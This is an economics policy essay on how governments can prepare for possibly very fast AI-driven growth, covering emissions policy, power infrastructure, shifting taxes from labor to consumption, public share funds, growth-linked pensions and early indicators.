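Cutting emissions too quickly wastes money on clean energy that would be cheaper later, but cutting them too slowly adds carbon dioxide that keeps warming the planet for centuries. A fast-growing world might be able to remove that carbon, while a slow-growing one might not be able to afford removal on the same scale. Even fast growth couldn't bring back most of the species lost in the meantime. Delaying cuts in the hope of a boom therefore makes sense only if the boom is likely.

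The type of policy matters more. A carbon price that follows a fixed schedule lets emissions rise if the economy grows much faster than expected. A cap on emissions holds at any growth rate, because the price of permits rises with demand. The cap's weakness is political, since governments can loosen it when permits become expensive.

### Power plants and other long-lived infrastructure

A power plant may run for 40 years, so its builders need some view of demand in the 2060s. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 1.75 percent a year, annual economic growth of 2 percent raises energy use by only 9 percent over that time, while growth of 10 percent raises it 22-fold. Weighted by the probabilities in the example, energy use roughly doubles on average. Building for that average would leave about half the capacity idle if growth is slow and fall far short of demand if it is fast.

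Preparing to add energy capacity costs less than building it. Governments can approve sites, reserve land for power lines and shorten permit procedures, then add capacity in small units as demand appears. At 10 percent growth, energy use would double every nine years, so it could double before a ten-year approval process is finished. If growth stays slow, the unused permits will have cost little.

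Building ahead of demand is riskier because AI investment could also collapse. Baker estimates that this investment accounts for $430 billion of US spending, or 1.6 percent of GDP, and expects it to fall to near zero if the bubble bursts. Households could then pay for power plants built for data centers. Regulators can reduce that risk by making data center owners pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they never use it.

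For other infrastructure, a chance of fast growth is a reason to build less. A railway line for office commuters looks doubtful in a future where office employment falls by a fifth within four years, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario. A boom that raises interest rates would also hurt projects that pay off slowly. A dam that returns 4 percent a year is worth building if borrowing costs 3 percent, but not if it costs 10. Construction can't be reversed, so projects that would pay off only after many decades deserve the closest look.

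### Taxes on labor

The argument that a boom pays for itself is weakest for taxes. A 25 percent tax on labor income raises 15 percent of GDP when labor earns 60 percent of income, but only 11 percent of GDP when labor earns 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

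They recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, because people eventually spend both. It taxes the owners of machines without discouraging people from saving and building more of them.

A country that shifted taxes from labor to consumption to prepare for a boom would lose little if the boom never came, because in standard tax theory the mix of the two makes little difference in today's economy. However, retirees living on savings would pay more, and the government would have to compensate the poorer ones. A consumption tax could also raise less than expected during the boom, when investors would put most of their income into new machines and displaced workers would need support.

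Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would miss that activity, so they would tax the systems' capital directly. A higher tax gives people more to consume now but leaves fewer machines to produce for them later. In a simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. If machines earned 84 percent a year, as in the earlier example of 30 percent growth, the tax would take only about a twentieth of their return.

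Timing matters because the same tax can be useful in one stage and harmful in another. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing chips or robots too early would discourage investment while people still benefit from it. A tax on AI services suits the earlier stage if it falls only on final consumers. Governments could collect it through an existing sales or value-added tax.

Waiting could also make it harder to raise taxes on capital, which are currently low. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* that the tax rate on capital income is over 40 percent lower than the rate on income generally. If profits surge, the owners of capital will have more money to oppose an increase. A consumption tax reduces this problem because the government can introduce it after people have made their fortunes and still collect when they spend them.

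### What to do before anyone knows

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, thinks fast change from AI should be central to planning. In *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes, he writes that people should ideally be "a bit over-attentive" to rapid change, as a careful driver is to danger. He would plan for stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than more of the same, because growth can't continue at today's rate for another 10,000 years. At 2 percent a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in that time, more than the galaxy's atoms could support.

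We can infer little about this century from that limit. Karnofsky's case for paying attention is stronger, because the effort of studying an unlikely future is very small compared with the harm of being unprepared for it. But paying attention doesn't require spending money as if the boom were coming. He advises against rushing to "do something" and recommends actions that are good in many circumstances.

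*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also takes AI seriously but expects people and organizations to set the pace of change. It argues for reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Faced with a bottleneck such as slow clinical trials, Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, whereas some people treat the bottleneck as settling the argument.

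Better drug testing would be worth having at any growth rate. But Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their program, and its two parts can conflict because removing bottlenecks lets AI spread faster, which leaves workers and governments less time to adapt.

The most concrete proposals come from Dynan and colleagues, who compare waiting with buying insurance. Waiting lets policymakers fit their response to what actually happens. But after competition from China eliminated many American factory jobs, much of the policy debate took place only once the damage had become entrenched. They therefore suggest starting two policies on a small scale:

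- A modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. It would cover other causes of job loss and could include wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.
- A public fund that buys shares in companies, so that everyone owns part of the capital that AI might make more valuable.

The first would be useful even without AI, because trade and older technologies will keep eliminating jobs. The second is riskier. If the government borrows to buy shares, it loses money when they do badly. If it buys only listed companies, it could also miss much of the gain, because privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000.

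A modest fund also wouldn't insure much. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, compensating office workers takes about 9 percent of GDP a year, and capital earns an annual return of 8.3 percent. To pay for this from its income, the fund would need to own capital worth more than a year's GDP, or about a quarter of all the capital in the country. Starting small makes sense only if Congress would expand the fund later.

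Some responses can wait. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, which is roughly a sixth of GDP and almost as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, the same payments would take a little over 2 percent of GDP. The government doesn't need to introduce them in advance, as long as it can tax the new income when it arrives.

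### Building growth into the plans

Official bodies can publish extreme scenarios separately from their baselines, as Sytsma (2025) did for the research organization RAND in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. One scenario allows only tools that assist people, while the other has AI agents that match people at their work and can copy themselves. Publishing both shows the range, but readers may ignore the more extreme scenario or mistake it for a forecast. An extreme scenario is more useful if someone has to act on it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. A finance ministry could similarly give its pension and debt offices a scenario with 10 percent growth, flat wages and high interest rates, and ask them which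 of their plans would fail.

Probabilities would help planners decide how much protection to buy. Suppose a policy wastes 0.1 percent of GDP if growth stays slow and saves 5 percent if it takes off. Counting every dollar equally, the policy is worthwhile if the chance of a take-off exceeds about 2 percent. Experts' estimates of the chance of very fast growth differ too much for anyone to publish a single reliable figure, but planners considering this policy only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 2 percent. The disagreement would matter much more for a policy that breaks even at 10 percent.

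Governments can also write rules that respond to growth. For example, pensions could rise with prices plus half of any real wage growth above 3 percent a year. The extra increase would cost nothing in an ordinary decade. If real wages grew by 10 percent a year, pensions would double in real terms in 20 years, while real wages would rise almost sevenfold.

The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A rule that ties pensions to wages gives retirees none of the gains if they all go to capital. A rule tied to GDP would raise pensions in that case, but taxes on wages couldn't pay for the increase. Statisticians also revise GDP figures long after a government has paid the benefits, and Congress can override any formula.

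Dynan and colleagues propose automatic triggers for their insurance policies. Help for displaced workers could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and purchases of shares could start if capital's share of income rose too far. Using both measures is important because capital's share can rise quickly while unemployment stays low. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, unemployment is only 4.6 percent in 2030 and would never reach a threshold of 6 percent, but capital's share rises by four points in four years, nearly as much as labor's share fell in the four decades after 1980. An ordinary recession could also push unemployment over the threshold even if AI had no effect on jobs.

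Economic statistics arrive late, so Korinek recommends also watching research breakthroughs, new products, use of AI at work and financial markets. Each of these indicators can mislead. In 2024, his examples of research advances included AI that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medalist, but two years later growth had still not exploded. Stock prices and interest rates reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

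The use of AI at work is more closely tied to growth. Korinek and colleagues point out that statisticians could measure AI's reach, adoption and gain per task, along with how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. If people were using AI for well over 5 percent of all tasks by mid-2028, the economy would be ahead of the substantial scenario. That would be a good reason to rerun official projections and start approving sites for power plants. A government should wait until wages, profits and tax receipts have also moved before making permanent changes to pensions or taxes.
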